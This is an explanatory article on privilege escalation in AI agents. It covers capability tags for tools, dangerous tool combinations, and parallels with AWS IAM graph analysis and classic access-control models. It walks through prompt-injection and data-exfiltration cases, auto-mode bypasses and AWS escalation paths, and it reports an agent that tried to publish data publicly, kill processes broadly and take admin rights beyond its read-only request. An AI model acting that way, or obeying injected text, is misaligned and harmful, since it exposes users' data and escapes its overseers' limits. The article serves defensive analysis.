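# Mapping Privilege Escalation in AI Agents: Capability Tags for Tools and Dangerous Tool Combinations

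## Tool grants, prompt injection and five kinds of capability

In computer security, privilege escalation means a person or program gaining powers that nobody meant to give it. AI agents are vulnerable to an indirect form of it. An agent acts through tools, such as functions that read a mailbox or run a command, and tools that are harmless individually can together let an outsider steal data, run code or make lasting changes. To map the risk, an analyst labels each tool with the capabilities it provides, works out what the agent could do with all its tools together, and flags the dangerous combinations, ideally before the agent starts work. Cloud security teams have done a similar analysis of user account permissions for years.

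### Agents, hosts and servers

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language-model-based system that observes its environment, keeps state over many turns, plans sequences of actions, and changes its environment by calling tools or messaging other agents. The model itself only produces text, so it needs tools to do anything else. A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside the conversation.

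Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the cycle of a tool call. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tool definitions, and the model writes a structured request for one of them. The software executes the request and adds whatever the tool returns to the model's context, the running text that the model reads to work out its next step.

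That surrounding software, called the host, is the application that runs the model, connects it to tools and may ask the user for approval. Chat applications and coding assistants can both be hosts. The tool grant is the set of tools, with their settings and credentials, that an agent may use in a session. The definition includes settings and credentials because they change what a tool can reach. An email tool that can write only to colleagues makes for a different grant than one that can write to anybody, even if the two tools have the same name.

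Hosts do not have to supply all these tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting hosts to servers, which are programs that offer tools and may run on the user's machine or elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a client-host-server design in which the host creates a separate client for each server. MCP is designed to let users combine many servers in one host while keeping the servers partly isolated. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. But the model works from that history, so text from one supplier's server can influence a call to another's, even if the two servers never communicate directly.

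A user might connect a mail server from one company, an issue tracker from a second and a file tool from a hobbyist, and none of the three suppliers has reason to have examined how they work together. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the world.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an early demonstration of the risk of mixing tools from different servers. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs ran a malicious server, posing as a source of random facts, alongside a legitimate WhatsApp server. The malicious server changed its own tool description, the text that explains a tool to the model, and the agent then misused the WhatsApp tool and sent the user's message history to an outsider. An approval prompt for the malicious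 server's tool would not have protected the messages, because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The Invariant demonstration is a case of prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named the attack after SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a database through a form field. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to produce embarrassing or forbidden output. He argues that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as the model vendor's problem. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker may never use the application.

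The remedy for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing user data to the database separately from the command, so that the database never interprets the data as instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the preceding text, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Training and careful marking of outside text make a model less likely to follow injected instructions, but he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

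He proposes an older idea, the confused deputy, as the better guide. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at a commercial timesharing company. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were also in that directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

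Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no means of showing which it was using for a given write. An agent is in much the same position, with the user's credentials in hand and a stranger's text in its context. (Hardy's own remedy, a reference that both names a file and authorizes its use, goes by the name "capability", a narrower sense than the one in "capability tag".)

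A programmer can repair a compiler, but David C calls the language model "inherently confusable", which makes the agent's case worse. He concludes that the impact of an injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Surapani and colleagues likewise hold that severity depends on the authority the agent can reach when it is compromised, however clever the injected text. Tool grants are worth studying because an agent's owner cannot control what strangers write, but can choose which tools the agent has when it reads their text.

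### Permitted calls that add up to harm

Surapani and colleagues favour checking every tool call before it runs, but they give an example of harm that checking each call in isolation would miss: an agent reads a sensitive file, then sends an email. A sensible policy permits both steps, because an office assistant that could not read files or send mail would be of little use. The harm depends on the order of the calls and the data passed between them, and a checker that keeps no record of earlier calls cannot detect either. Chu describes the same pattern as harm that comes from the composition of authorized actions.

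A checker that inspects arguments may flag an unfamiliar recipient. But an email to a customer can have a valid address and still contain another customer's records, and the checker can't recognise the problem without information about where the text in the body came from. One solution is to track information as it moves through a session. Another is to examine the tool grant beforehand and determine which sequences of tool calls it would allow.

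### The lethal trifecta

Willison's June 2025 post popularized the second approach by reducing the question to three conditions. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which he called the lethal trifecta. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that cause the agent to send the private data out through the external channel.

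All three can come from a single source. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which let an agent read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material. Any tool that requests a web address also provides an outward channel, since the address itself can contain stolen text. Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability. The vendors mostly responded by closing the outward channel, but no vendor can do that for a user who combines the three parts from different suppliers.

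Filters for malicious instructions miss some attacks, and an attacker can keep trying. Willison gives products that claim to catch "95% of attacks" a failing grade by the standards of web security, and Willison (2025) later said the same of 99%. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 5% miss rate an attacker has better than even odds after 14 attempts, and at 1% after 69. Real attempts are not independent. Some wordings will fail every time, but an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts. Surapani and colleagues add that a residual rate of a few per cent may be tolerable for text quality but is too high for irreversible actions.

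Willison concludes that the safe course is to remove one of the three parts, and that the outward channel is generally the easiest to remove. But many useful agents need all three.

### Five capability tags

An analyst can use the trifecta's three parts as capability tags for individual tools. Two more tags, for running code and making lasting changes, extend the scheme to risks beyond data theft.

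| Capability tag | What the tool can do | Two example tools |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Bring text written by an outsider into the model's context | A web page reader; an inbox reader |
| Private data | Read information that outsiders should not see | A customer database query; a private code search |
| Execution | Run code or shell commands | A command-line tool; a Python interpreter |
| Persistent write | Make a change that outlasts the session | A file editor; a tool that stores notes for later sessions |
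| Egress | Carry information to someone outside the trusted system | An email sender; a tool that requests any web address |

A tool can carry several tags. The inbox reader brings in strangers' text and exposes private correspondence, and the web page reader also has egress if the model may choose the address. A tool's tags can also depend on settings, sometimes in ways its name does not suggest. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, which could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, the mail program loaded images from outside websites, and those image requests could leak data, so the tool had egress even though the email went to the user.

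Untrusted input is usually how an attacker gains influence over the agent. The other four tags describe what the attacker can get as a result: secrets, a machine to run code on, a lasting foothold and an outbound channel. If an agent with powerful tools reads nothing from outsiders, an injection has no obvious way in, but it can still arrive through the tools themselves. In the Invariant demonstration, the hostile text was in a tool's description and reached the agent before any tool had fetched anything.

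Harm can also occur without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports three near misses inside the company, all stopped by an automated check. In the first, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Anthropic's model Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, it tried to kill processes across some two thousand groups of running programs. In the third, it was asked for read-only access to billing and tried to obtain a role with full administrative control. An agent that has both private data and egress, or execution alone, deserves some attention even where the trigger is missing.

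Attackers' goals show most clearly why the two extra tags are needed. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a systematization of attacks on agents, lists seven goals, including stealing data, using the agent's privileges to run code on its machine, making fraudulent payments, and planting a backdoor that survives the session. An agent that reads web pages and edits files, but has no secrets to steal and no outward channel, lacks two parts of the trifecta. A hostile page could still lead it to delete or alter the files. In a November 2025 post reproduced by Glama (2025), Willison acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data exfiltration and misses "even nastier" risks, and he welcomed Meta's Rule of Two for adding changes of state. In the online discussion of that post, *New prompt injection papers*, he added that untrusted input combined with the ability to change state can do harm even without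 access to private data.

Lasting changes can also carry an attack into a session that looks clean. Chu describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory during a routine search and affects unrelated work weeks later. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point has found attackers planting configuration files that agents load and trust in later sessions. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that poisoned memory was among four attacks on agents that research teams published within ten days in July 2026.

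The five tags do not cover every risk. Dehghantanha's list includes running up the victim's bills, which an attacker might do by repeatedly calling a harmless but expensive tool. The persistent write tag also covers both a stored note and a bank transfer, although few people would consider them equally risky.

### What an agent could do, and what it probably will

Capability tags describe what an agent could do with the tools it has been granted. They do not cover how its model is likely to respond to a prompt injection, or what a control would block if the model complied. These three questions need different evidence, and an answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to another.

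Agents have become much less likely to obey injected instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection evaluation it reports.

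Anthropic also commissioned a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in auto mode, where a classifier reviews each tool call in place of the user. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models themselves. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, under its own automatic review, succeeded 5.83% of the time.

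Zero successes in 720 trials is impressive, though even if the trials were fully independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%. A bigger problem is that the testers had optimized their attacks against an older model. Within weeks, the researcher Johann Rehberger had built an attack for auto mode itself, and Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that it got the agent to execute hostile code. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and two configurations of a variant succeeded in three and four of five. These samples are tiny, and we can infer little from them about ordinary use. The two results do not conflict, because a fixed test measures how often a given set of attacks works, and an adversary needs to find only one that does.

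Controls also need to be tested. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers complete a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. On this evidence, human approval is a weak control. The classifier is much better, but it still let through about one command in nine, and Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

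OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison praises, uses fixed rules rather than a model's judgment to limit outbound requests that could carry data away. It does not keep injections out of what ChatGPT reads, so a hostile document can still distort an answer. Fixed rules can also have gaps. Willison reports that a researcher extracted a user's name, home city and employer through an exception in the rules for Claude's web-fetching tool. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

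An analysis of the grant starts from Dehghantanha's assumption that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and traces how far the consequences could extend, without using any of these percentages. Because the result is a worst case, it will flag some agents that never come to harm. It also stays valid when someone finds a new attack wording that works, whereas a measured success rate does not. Surapani and colleagues note that the field still has no standard benchmark that scores defences by the severity of what an obedient agent could reach.

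## Cloud identity graphs and Android permission rules

Cloud security teams compute this kind of worst case for user accounts by assuming that an intruder will use every permission an identity holds, then working out how far the intruder could get. Researchers have tested these methods and shown what they miss. The best-documented case is Amazon Web Services (AWS).

### Principals, policies and roles

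AWS controls access through Identity and Access Management (IAM), which checks each request against a set of rules. A principal is an identity that can make requests, such as a user or a role. A user usually represents one person or program. A role has permissions but no fixed owner, and a user or AWS service that takes on the role receives temporary credentials for it. Policies determine what each principal may do, using statements that allow or deny certain actions on certain resources, such as reading the files in one storage folder.

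It can be hard to tell from a policy what its holder can do. Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* (2025) gives the example of a short wildcard statement that allows every action whose name begins with "Describe" in EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service. The wildcard covers almost 200 actions, and AWS often adds more. A second statement may deny one of them. Other restrictions can apply to the whole account, the principal or the resource. A role also has a trust policy, which determines who may assume it. A principal's effective permissions are the actions it can still take after AWS applies all these rules.

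*IAM-Deescalate*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that 99% of cloud users, roles and service accounts had excessive permissions, in a sample of more than 680,000 identities from 200 organizations. That figure does not measure how many of them could take over an account, because it takes only one unneeded permission to edit policies to make a takeover possible in some cases, while many other unneeded permissions, such as listing virtual machines, do little harm.

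### One permission alone, and three together

AWS keeps several versions of a policy and enforces one of them. A user who can create new versions of a policy that governs their own account can write one that allows everything and put it into force. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), which presents a catalogue of AWS escalation techniques, classes this as self-escalation, and it requires only one permission, `iam:CreatePolicyVersion`. Whether that permission is dangerous depends on which policy it covers. If the policy governs only a test account, the user gains control of only that account.

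Other escalations need a combination of permissions. AWS Lambda runs short programs, called functions, on demand. Each function has the permissions of a role, which its creator chooses and, in AWS's terms, "passes" to it. Suppose a developer is allowed to create functions, invoke them and pass them a role stronger than the developer's own. The developer can then run code with the stronger role's permissions by creating a function with that role and invoking it.

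Each of the three permissions is fairly harmless without the others. Someone who can only invoke functions can run only code that other people wrote, and someone who can pass a role gains nothing without a service to pass it to. Many developers need all three for normal work, so a reviewer who checked them individually would have no reason to object.

The escalation also depends on what else is in the account. The account must have a role that trusts the Lambda service, and the developer gains control of the whole account only if that role is an administrator. Datadog Security Labs gives another example, the permission to replace the code of existing functions. If the account has no functions, this permission can't be used to escalate. If the functions have no roles, the attacker's code can run but gains no new permissions. The code also runs only if the attacker or something else invokes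 the function. The catalogue therefore lists each technique's prerequisites separately for gaining administrative access and for gaining any further access.

The catalogue also lists two variants of the Lambda technique, in which the attacker connects the function to an event source that triggers it, or changes who may invoke it, instead of invoking it directly. A checker that looked only for the original three permissions would miss both.

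### How Principal Mapper finds a path

Principal Mapper (PMapper), an open-source tool that Erik Steringer wrote at the security firm NCC Group, looks for indirect access of this kind across a whole account. It represents the account as a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them (NCC Group, *Principal Mapper*).

1. PMapper collects the account's users, roles and policies, and makes each user and role a node. DEF CON's *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, the tool's listing at the DEF CON security conference, explains that it marks a node as an administrator if the node can effectively call any operation on any resource.
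2. It then checks whether each principal can authenticate as another, and draws an edge where it can. The simplest edge comes from permission to take on a role. Others come from resetting a user's password, creating a new access key, or passing a role to a machine that the principal controls.
3. Finally, it searches for non-administrators from which the edges lead to an administrator.

PMapper simulates AWS's authorization rules on the analyst's computer to decide whether a request would succeed. *Tool Release* (Steringer, 2021) describes a version that added organization-wide restrictions, limits on individual principals and policies attached to resources to the simulation. Without these, the graph would contain edges that AWS would block.

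Unit 42 gives an example with five principals. User A can take on role B. Role B can log in as user C by resetting C's password or creating an access key for C. B can also act as role D by passing D to a virtual machine that B controls. User E has no connection to the rest. C and D are administrators, so B is one step from control of the account and A is two steps away, even if A's own policies only allow it to take on B.

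For a principal *v*, let *P*(*v*) be the permissions it holds directly and *R*(*v*) the set of principals it can reach along the edges, including itself. The effective reach of *v* is the union of *P*(*u*) over every *u* in *R*(*v*). If *v* is not an administrator but *R*(*v*) contains one, *v* is at risk. The same idea applies to agents, where an escalation edge is any link that lets one capability lead to another.

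The union is useful even when the user cannot become an administrator. An analyst can ask PMapper whether a user can read a particular file, and PMapper will check the user and then every identity the user could become. A user with no permission to read the file may be able to start a virtual machine whose role can read it. If a company's most valuable asset is its customer database, a path from an intern's account to a role that can read the database could matter as much as a path to an administrator.

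### Breaking the edges

IAM-Deescalate, Unit 42's repair tool, starts from PMapper's graph and looks for edges from non-administrator principals to administrators. For each edge, it finds the smallest set of permissions whose removal would break the edge, and adds a policy that explicitly denies them. In the five-principal example, it would deny role B permission to reset C's password, create a key for C or pass role D. Operators can review the plan before applying it and undo it afterwards.

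Unit 42 calls B the only risky principal in that example, but A is also risky by Unit 42's own definition, because a path leads from A through B to an administrator. Removing B's ability to become C or D fixes both, since A can then reach nothing beyond B, and A can still use B for legitimate purposes. The tool therefore has to change far fewer policies than if it removed every permission along every path.

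Unit 42 tested the tool on Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, a practice environment with over 250 IAM resources and 31 escalation techniques. They ran three scanners on 31 principals, each with one technique, before and after the repair.

| Scanner | Flagged before repair | Correctly flagged after repair | Wrongly flagged after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Pacu | 21 | 5 | 0 |
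| Cloudsplaining | 19 | 5 | 14 |

IAM-Deescalate fixed 24 of the 31 techniques (77%), exactly the 24 that PMapper had detected. It broke every edge PMapper found, so the 77% reflects PMapper's detection more than IAM-Deescalate's repairs. Both other scanners caught five of the seven techniques PMapper missed, and no scanner caught the other two, so the three scanners together would have found 29.

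Cloudsplaining raised its 14 false alarms because it evaluates each policy separately, so it kept flagging the old permissions even though a new policy denied them. A scanner must compute effective permissions to detect that an account has been repaired.

The test checked whether escalation paths remained, not whether people could still do their jobs. A developer who loses permission to pass a highly privileged role can no longer escalate through it, but may also be unable to deploy a function that needs that role.

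### Which tools and catalogues are current

The 77% figure also depends on how many techniques people knew about at the time. Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs listed 21 in 2018. Seth Art, then at Bishop Fox, extended the list to 31 in 2021, mostly by reading PMapper's source code, which must have favoured PMapper in later tests. By December 2025 the Pathfinding.cloud catalogue, also Art's work, had 65 entries. The open-source tools that Datadog Security Labs evaluated, including PMapper, all missed the same 27, so PMapper could detect at most 38 of the 65, or 58%. IAM-Deescalate repairs only what PMapper finds, so it has the same limit.

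Some of these tools have had little upkeep. The code repository for Palo Alto Networks' *IAM-Deescalate* (2022) did not change between September 2022, less than two months after its creation, and August 2023, when a public index last checked it. ramimac (2024), in *An AWS IAM Security Tooling Reference [2024]* lists a fork of PMapper, an independent copy that other developers had maintained more recently than the original. It also describes two other tools, awspx and SkyArk, as unmaintained.

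Two newer projects, Pathfinding.cloud and Neph, were active in late 2025. Pathfinding.cloud is an open, machine-readable catalogue. Anyone can contribute a technique, and each entry records which tools detect it. Neph, from Security Risk Advisors, is a graph tool that its makers described as an alpha release in November 2025. Analysts can add new kinds of resource without rewriting the program. Neph also uses an edge called a lead to mark a connection that may or may not work. For instance, a role's trust policy might name a user but include conditions that the user cannot meet. Neph draws a lead, and the analyst then runs a simulation to check it.

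A catalogue helps only if someone keeps adding to it, because each new AWS service that can run code with a role may create another path. Variants of known paths are also easy to miss. Art gives the example of CloudFormation, a service that builds cloud resources from templates. People had long known that someone who could pass a role to CloudFormation might escalate by creating a "stack" of resources, but nobody had documented the nearly identical route through "stack sets".

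### No algorithm can check every permission system

Even a complete catalogue would face a theoretical limit. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no single algorithm can determine, for every permission system, whether a given right could end up somewhere new.

Their model describes a system by an access matrix, a table with a row for every subject, such as a running program, and a column for every object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, so one subject can have rights over another. Each cell contains its subject's rights over its object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a list of basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give someone else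 permission to read it. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that did not already contain it.

By this definition, most ordinary sharing is a leak, since any owner who can share a file makes the system "unsafe". Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trusted subjects from the table before running the test, so that it shows only what the others could do without them. PMapper has an option to leave existing administrators out of its results for a similar purpose.

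The proof constructs a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine works on a tape of cells, each containing a symbol. In the permission system, each cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. Each type of move has its own command, and when the machine runs out of tape, a command creates another subject. A particular right enters the table only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can determine for every permission system whether that right can leak.

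This argument depends on an unlimited supply of new subjects. If commands cannot create anything, the question becomes decidable, though still very hard in general. It is also decidable if each command performs only one basic operation, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too limited to be useful in practice. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the original analysis of how hard this one-operation case is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The error does not affect the undecidability proof.

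The theorem still allows a particular system to be proved safe, and its authors wrote that it "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems. PMapper avoids the problem by looking only for a fixed set of connections between the principals that exist at one moment. A computer can search this finite graph quickly, but an attacker may change the account along the way and open a path that was not in the original graph. Two of the techniques that PMapper missed in Unit 42's test involve such changes: adding oneself to a group with more permissions, and restoring an older version of a policy.

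### The take-grant model

The take-grant model allows unlimited creation and still has a fast solution. It restricts how rights can move. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets out the model as a graph of subjects and objects, in which each edge carries a set of rights. Only subjects can act, and they have four rules:

- **Take:** if *x* has the take right over *y*, then *x* can acquire any right that *y* has over *z*.
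- **Grant:** if *x* has the grant right over *y*, then *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has over *z*.
- **Create:** *x* can create a new node and choose its own rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* can give up rights it has over another node.

*A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) notes that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, which informal arguments tend to overlook. In the take-grant model, however, an algorithm can decide whether *x* can ever obtain a given right over *y* in time proportional to the size of the starting graph. For *x* to obtain the right, someone must already have it, and a suitable chain of take and grant edges must connect that holder to *x*. Anything that subjects create later does not change the answer.

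One surprising consequence is that rights can flow in both directions along a take edge. Suppose Bob can take rights from Alice and can read a secret file, while Alice has no rights over Bob. Alice can still get the right to read the file. She creates a new object over which she has both take and grant rights. Bob takes her grant right over the object and uses it to give the object his right to read the file. Alice then takes that right from the object. Bishop concludes that between cooperating subjects the direction of a take or grant edge does not matter. The analysis assumes that Bob will cooperate, which is reasonable if Bob is a program that an attacker can influence, though it may seem pessimistic if he is a trustworthy colleague.

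Bishop also distinguishes the transfer of rights from the transfer of information. If someone shows you a document you have no right to read, your rights are unchanged but you now know what is in it. He uses a second set of rules to track transfers of information. In one of them, *y* can read *z* and write to *x*, so information can pass from *z* to *x*. In another, *z* can write to a file that *x* can read, so information can also pass from *z* to *x*. The model treats every possible transfer as if it had happened.

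PMapper's graph mainly covers transfers of authority, in which one principal becomes able to act as another. An agent that reads a private file and emails it to a stranger gives the stranger no permissions, so an analyst also needs Bishop's information rules to detect the leak.

### Kirin's rules for Android apps

Kirin, a security service for Android phones, used a much simpler method that followed no chains and only checked whether an app had asked for a dangerous set of permissions. William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel described it in 2009 in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification*. At that time, an Android app came with a file listing all the permissions it wanted, and the user had to accept them all or not install the app. Few users could be expected to notice that two reasonable-looking permissions were dangerous together. Kirin checked this file against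 nine rules when the app was being installed.

| Requested by one app | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| Debugging control over other apps | Interfering with other apps |
| Phone state, audio recording and internet access | Recording phone calls and sending them out |
| Outgoing-call handling, audio recording and internet access | Recording outgoing calls and sending them out |
| Precise location, internet access and starting with the phone | Tracking the user continuously |
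| Approximate location, internet access and starting with the phone | Tracking the user continuously, less precisely |
| Receiving and writing text messages | Hiding or altering incoming messages |
| Sending and writing text messages | Sending messages and concealing them |
| Installing and removing shortcuts | Replacing a shortcut with one to a fake app |
| Setting default apps, and registering to handle calls | Taking over the phone's dialler |

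Most of these are combination rules, which flag a set of capabilities when a single holder has all of them. The debugging rule needs only one permission, and the dialler rule combines a permission with something else in the app's configuration.

The researchers applied the rules to 311 of the most popular apps in the official Android Market, and ten apps broke at least one. After a closer look, they judged that five had dangerous functions and that users should install them only with extreme caution. Judging by their descriptions, the other five had plausible reasons for the permissions they requested. For instance, an app that lets parents see where their children are needs much the same permissions as one used to stalk people.

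A check that flags only 3% of popular apps is unlikely to annoy many users, and half of the warnings were useful. The study does not show how many harmful apps Kirin missed, though, because nobody had established which of the other 301 apps were harmful. Results on popular apps are also weak evidence of how the rules would perform on apps that criminals wrote to get past them.

Kirin did not analyze an app's code, so it could not distinguish between two apps with the same permissions, even if one recorded audio only for voice notes and the other uploaded every call. A single permission also covered internet access to both the developer's own server and any other address. Because Kirin checked apps one at a time, it could also miss a dangerous set of permissions divided between two apps. An app with access to the microphone but not the internet could pass its recordings to another app with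 internet access, and neither would break a rule. PMapper's graph would be better suited to this last problem because it is designed to find powers that one party can obtain through another.

### From an agent's sandbox to the cloud account

In September 2026, research from the security company BeyondTrust showed how an AI agent's tools can connect to the AWS identity graph. The research examined Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, whose Code Interpreter lets an agent run code in a sandbox isolated from other systems. Smith (2026) reports in *A Package Name Was All It Took* that the researcher Sergio Garcia found two flaws in a helper function that installs software packages in the sandbox. The function did not check package names strictly enough, so a specially written name could make the sandbox run commands.

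A customer can attach an AWS role to the interpreter so that the agent's code can use other cloud services. If a role was attached, an extra way to run commands could be serious, even though the agent already had a tool for running code in the same sandbox. The commands could obtain the role's temporary credentials, and an attacker could use every permission the role had. This route to the customer's account did not exist without an attached role.

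AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), a bulletin published on June 17, attributes the first flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden characters. Amazon had released a stricter check in April, but Garcia bypassed it, and a second fix followed in July. For customers who cannot upgrade, AWS (2026) advises against passing the function any untrusted or model-generated text. This advice is difficult for an agent to follow, because the model normally decides which packages its code needs, and may do so after reading a web page or a stranger's email.

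The interpreter's sandbox held, according to an industry analyst whom Smith quotes, but the damage would have come from credentials that the customer had deliberately made available inside it. An analyst who looked only at the agent's tools would label the interpreter with the execution tag and might stop there because it was sandboxed. To find out how much damage the credentials could allow, the analyst has to identify the interpreter's role, make it the starting node in a graph like PMapper's, and see which other principals and data it can reach.

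The graph must also include agent services. By December 2025, Pathfinding.cloud had listed a technique involving AgentCore in which someone who can pass a role, and can create, start and use a Code Interpreter, may be able to gain that role's permissions. PMapper did not detect this technique, so an unmodified copy could miss a path from one interpreter's role to an administrator through a second interpreter with a stronger role.

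## An office assistant with eight tools, mapped step by step

An analyst can search an agent's tools for dangerous combinations much as PMapper searches an AWS account for paths to an administrator. The office assistant below is invented and small enough to check by hand.

### From cloud accounts to agent sessions

| In a cloud account | In an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Principal | Agent session |
| Permission | Tool with its settings |
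| Role assumption | Escalation edge |
| Administrator | Flagged combination |

The principal becomes a session because one agent may have different tools on different days. Role assumption becomes an escalation edge. An AWS user gains permissions by taking on a role, and an agent can gain a capability through actions such as reading a file that another agent wrote. The last row changes most because agents have no equivalent of an AWS administrator, who can do anything in the account. The analyst therefore has to decide which sets of capabilities no agent should hold together.

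An agent that runs in a company's cloud account belongs in both columns. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) describes BloodHound Enterprise, a commercial product that, like PMapper, maps attack paths through AWS accounts. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) extends the product to agents that have identities in Microsoft's Entra directory. In one example, a user with few permissions, whose own account might look harmless in a review, invokes an agent that reaches another service under the identity of the person who built it. Such a graph shows what an agent's credentials can reach, but not what its tools can do in combination.

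The translation from cloud permissions to agent tools fails at the language model, which chooses the agent's calls and can be redirected by text. A tool that fetches web pages therefore gives whoever wrote those pages a chance to influence everything else the agent does. In AWS, permission to read a file doesn't normally give the file's author any power over the reader, and an intruder has to steal a password or exploit some flaw to take over a user.

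Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACaM* that nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, because the model also selects which tools to call, in what order and with what arguments. The analyst therefore has to assume that any order is possible. Surapani and colleagues find that the cloud permission systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can restrict which kinds of tool an agent may use, but do not check whether a call is safe given what the agent has already read and written.

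Like Bishop, they separate authority from information, and they recommend keeping a graph of each. An inbox appears in both graphs, because the agent needs authority to read it and its contents come from strangers.

### Semantic privilege escalation

Chu defines semantic privilege escalation as a sequence of individually authorized tool calls whose combined effect goes beyond what the authorization was meant to allow. The earlier example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email fits this definition. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a very similar problem permission laundering.

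*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) defines privilege escalation more broadly, as any action an agent takes on its own beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. A single unnecessary tool call would qualify, even if it did no harm in combination with anything else.

Both definitions depend on what somebody intended, and a list of tools does not record intentions. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of the add-on instructions and code that agents load as "skills", notes that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. Sending a report to an outside service is fine if the user asked for that, but a breach if the user wanted a local summary. An analyst therefore cannot determine from the tool grant alone whether an agent has escalated its privileges. Once every tool has its tags, however, the analyst can determine exactly whether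 the tools would allow a particular kind of escalation.

### Union, closure and a subset test

Let *T*(*x*) be the set of capability tags on tool *x*. An agent with the tool grant *G* starts with the union of its tools' tags:

*C*₀ = ⋃ *T*(*x*), over every tool *x* in *G*

This is enough for one agent with no escalation edges. With several agents, the analyst has to record who holds what, so *C*₀ becomes a set of pairs (*a*, *t*), each meaning that agent *a* has tag *t*. An escalation edge *S* → (*b*, *t*) then means that if all the pairs in *S* are present, agent *b* gains tag *t*. The analyst applies the edges repeatedly:

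*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ ∪ {(*b*, *t*) : some edge *S* → (*b*, *t*) has *S* ⊆ *C*ᵢ}

When a round adds nothing, the calculation stops, and the result is the closure. It contains every agent's effective capabilities.

Closure only adds tags. With *n* agents and five tags there are 5*n* possible agent-tag pairs, so the process stops after at most 5*n* additions, and usually well before that because the agents start with some of the pairs. Even a large company could recompute the closure whenever somebody installed a tool.

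A combination rule *R* is also a set of tags. If *E*(*a*) is the set of effective capabilities of agent *a*, the rule flags the agent when *R* ⊆ *E*(*a*). The office example needs three rules:

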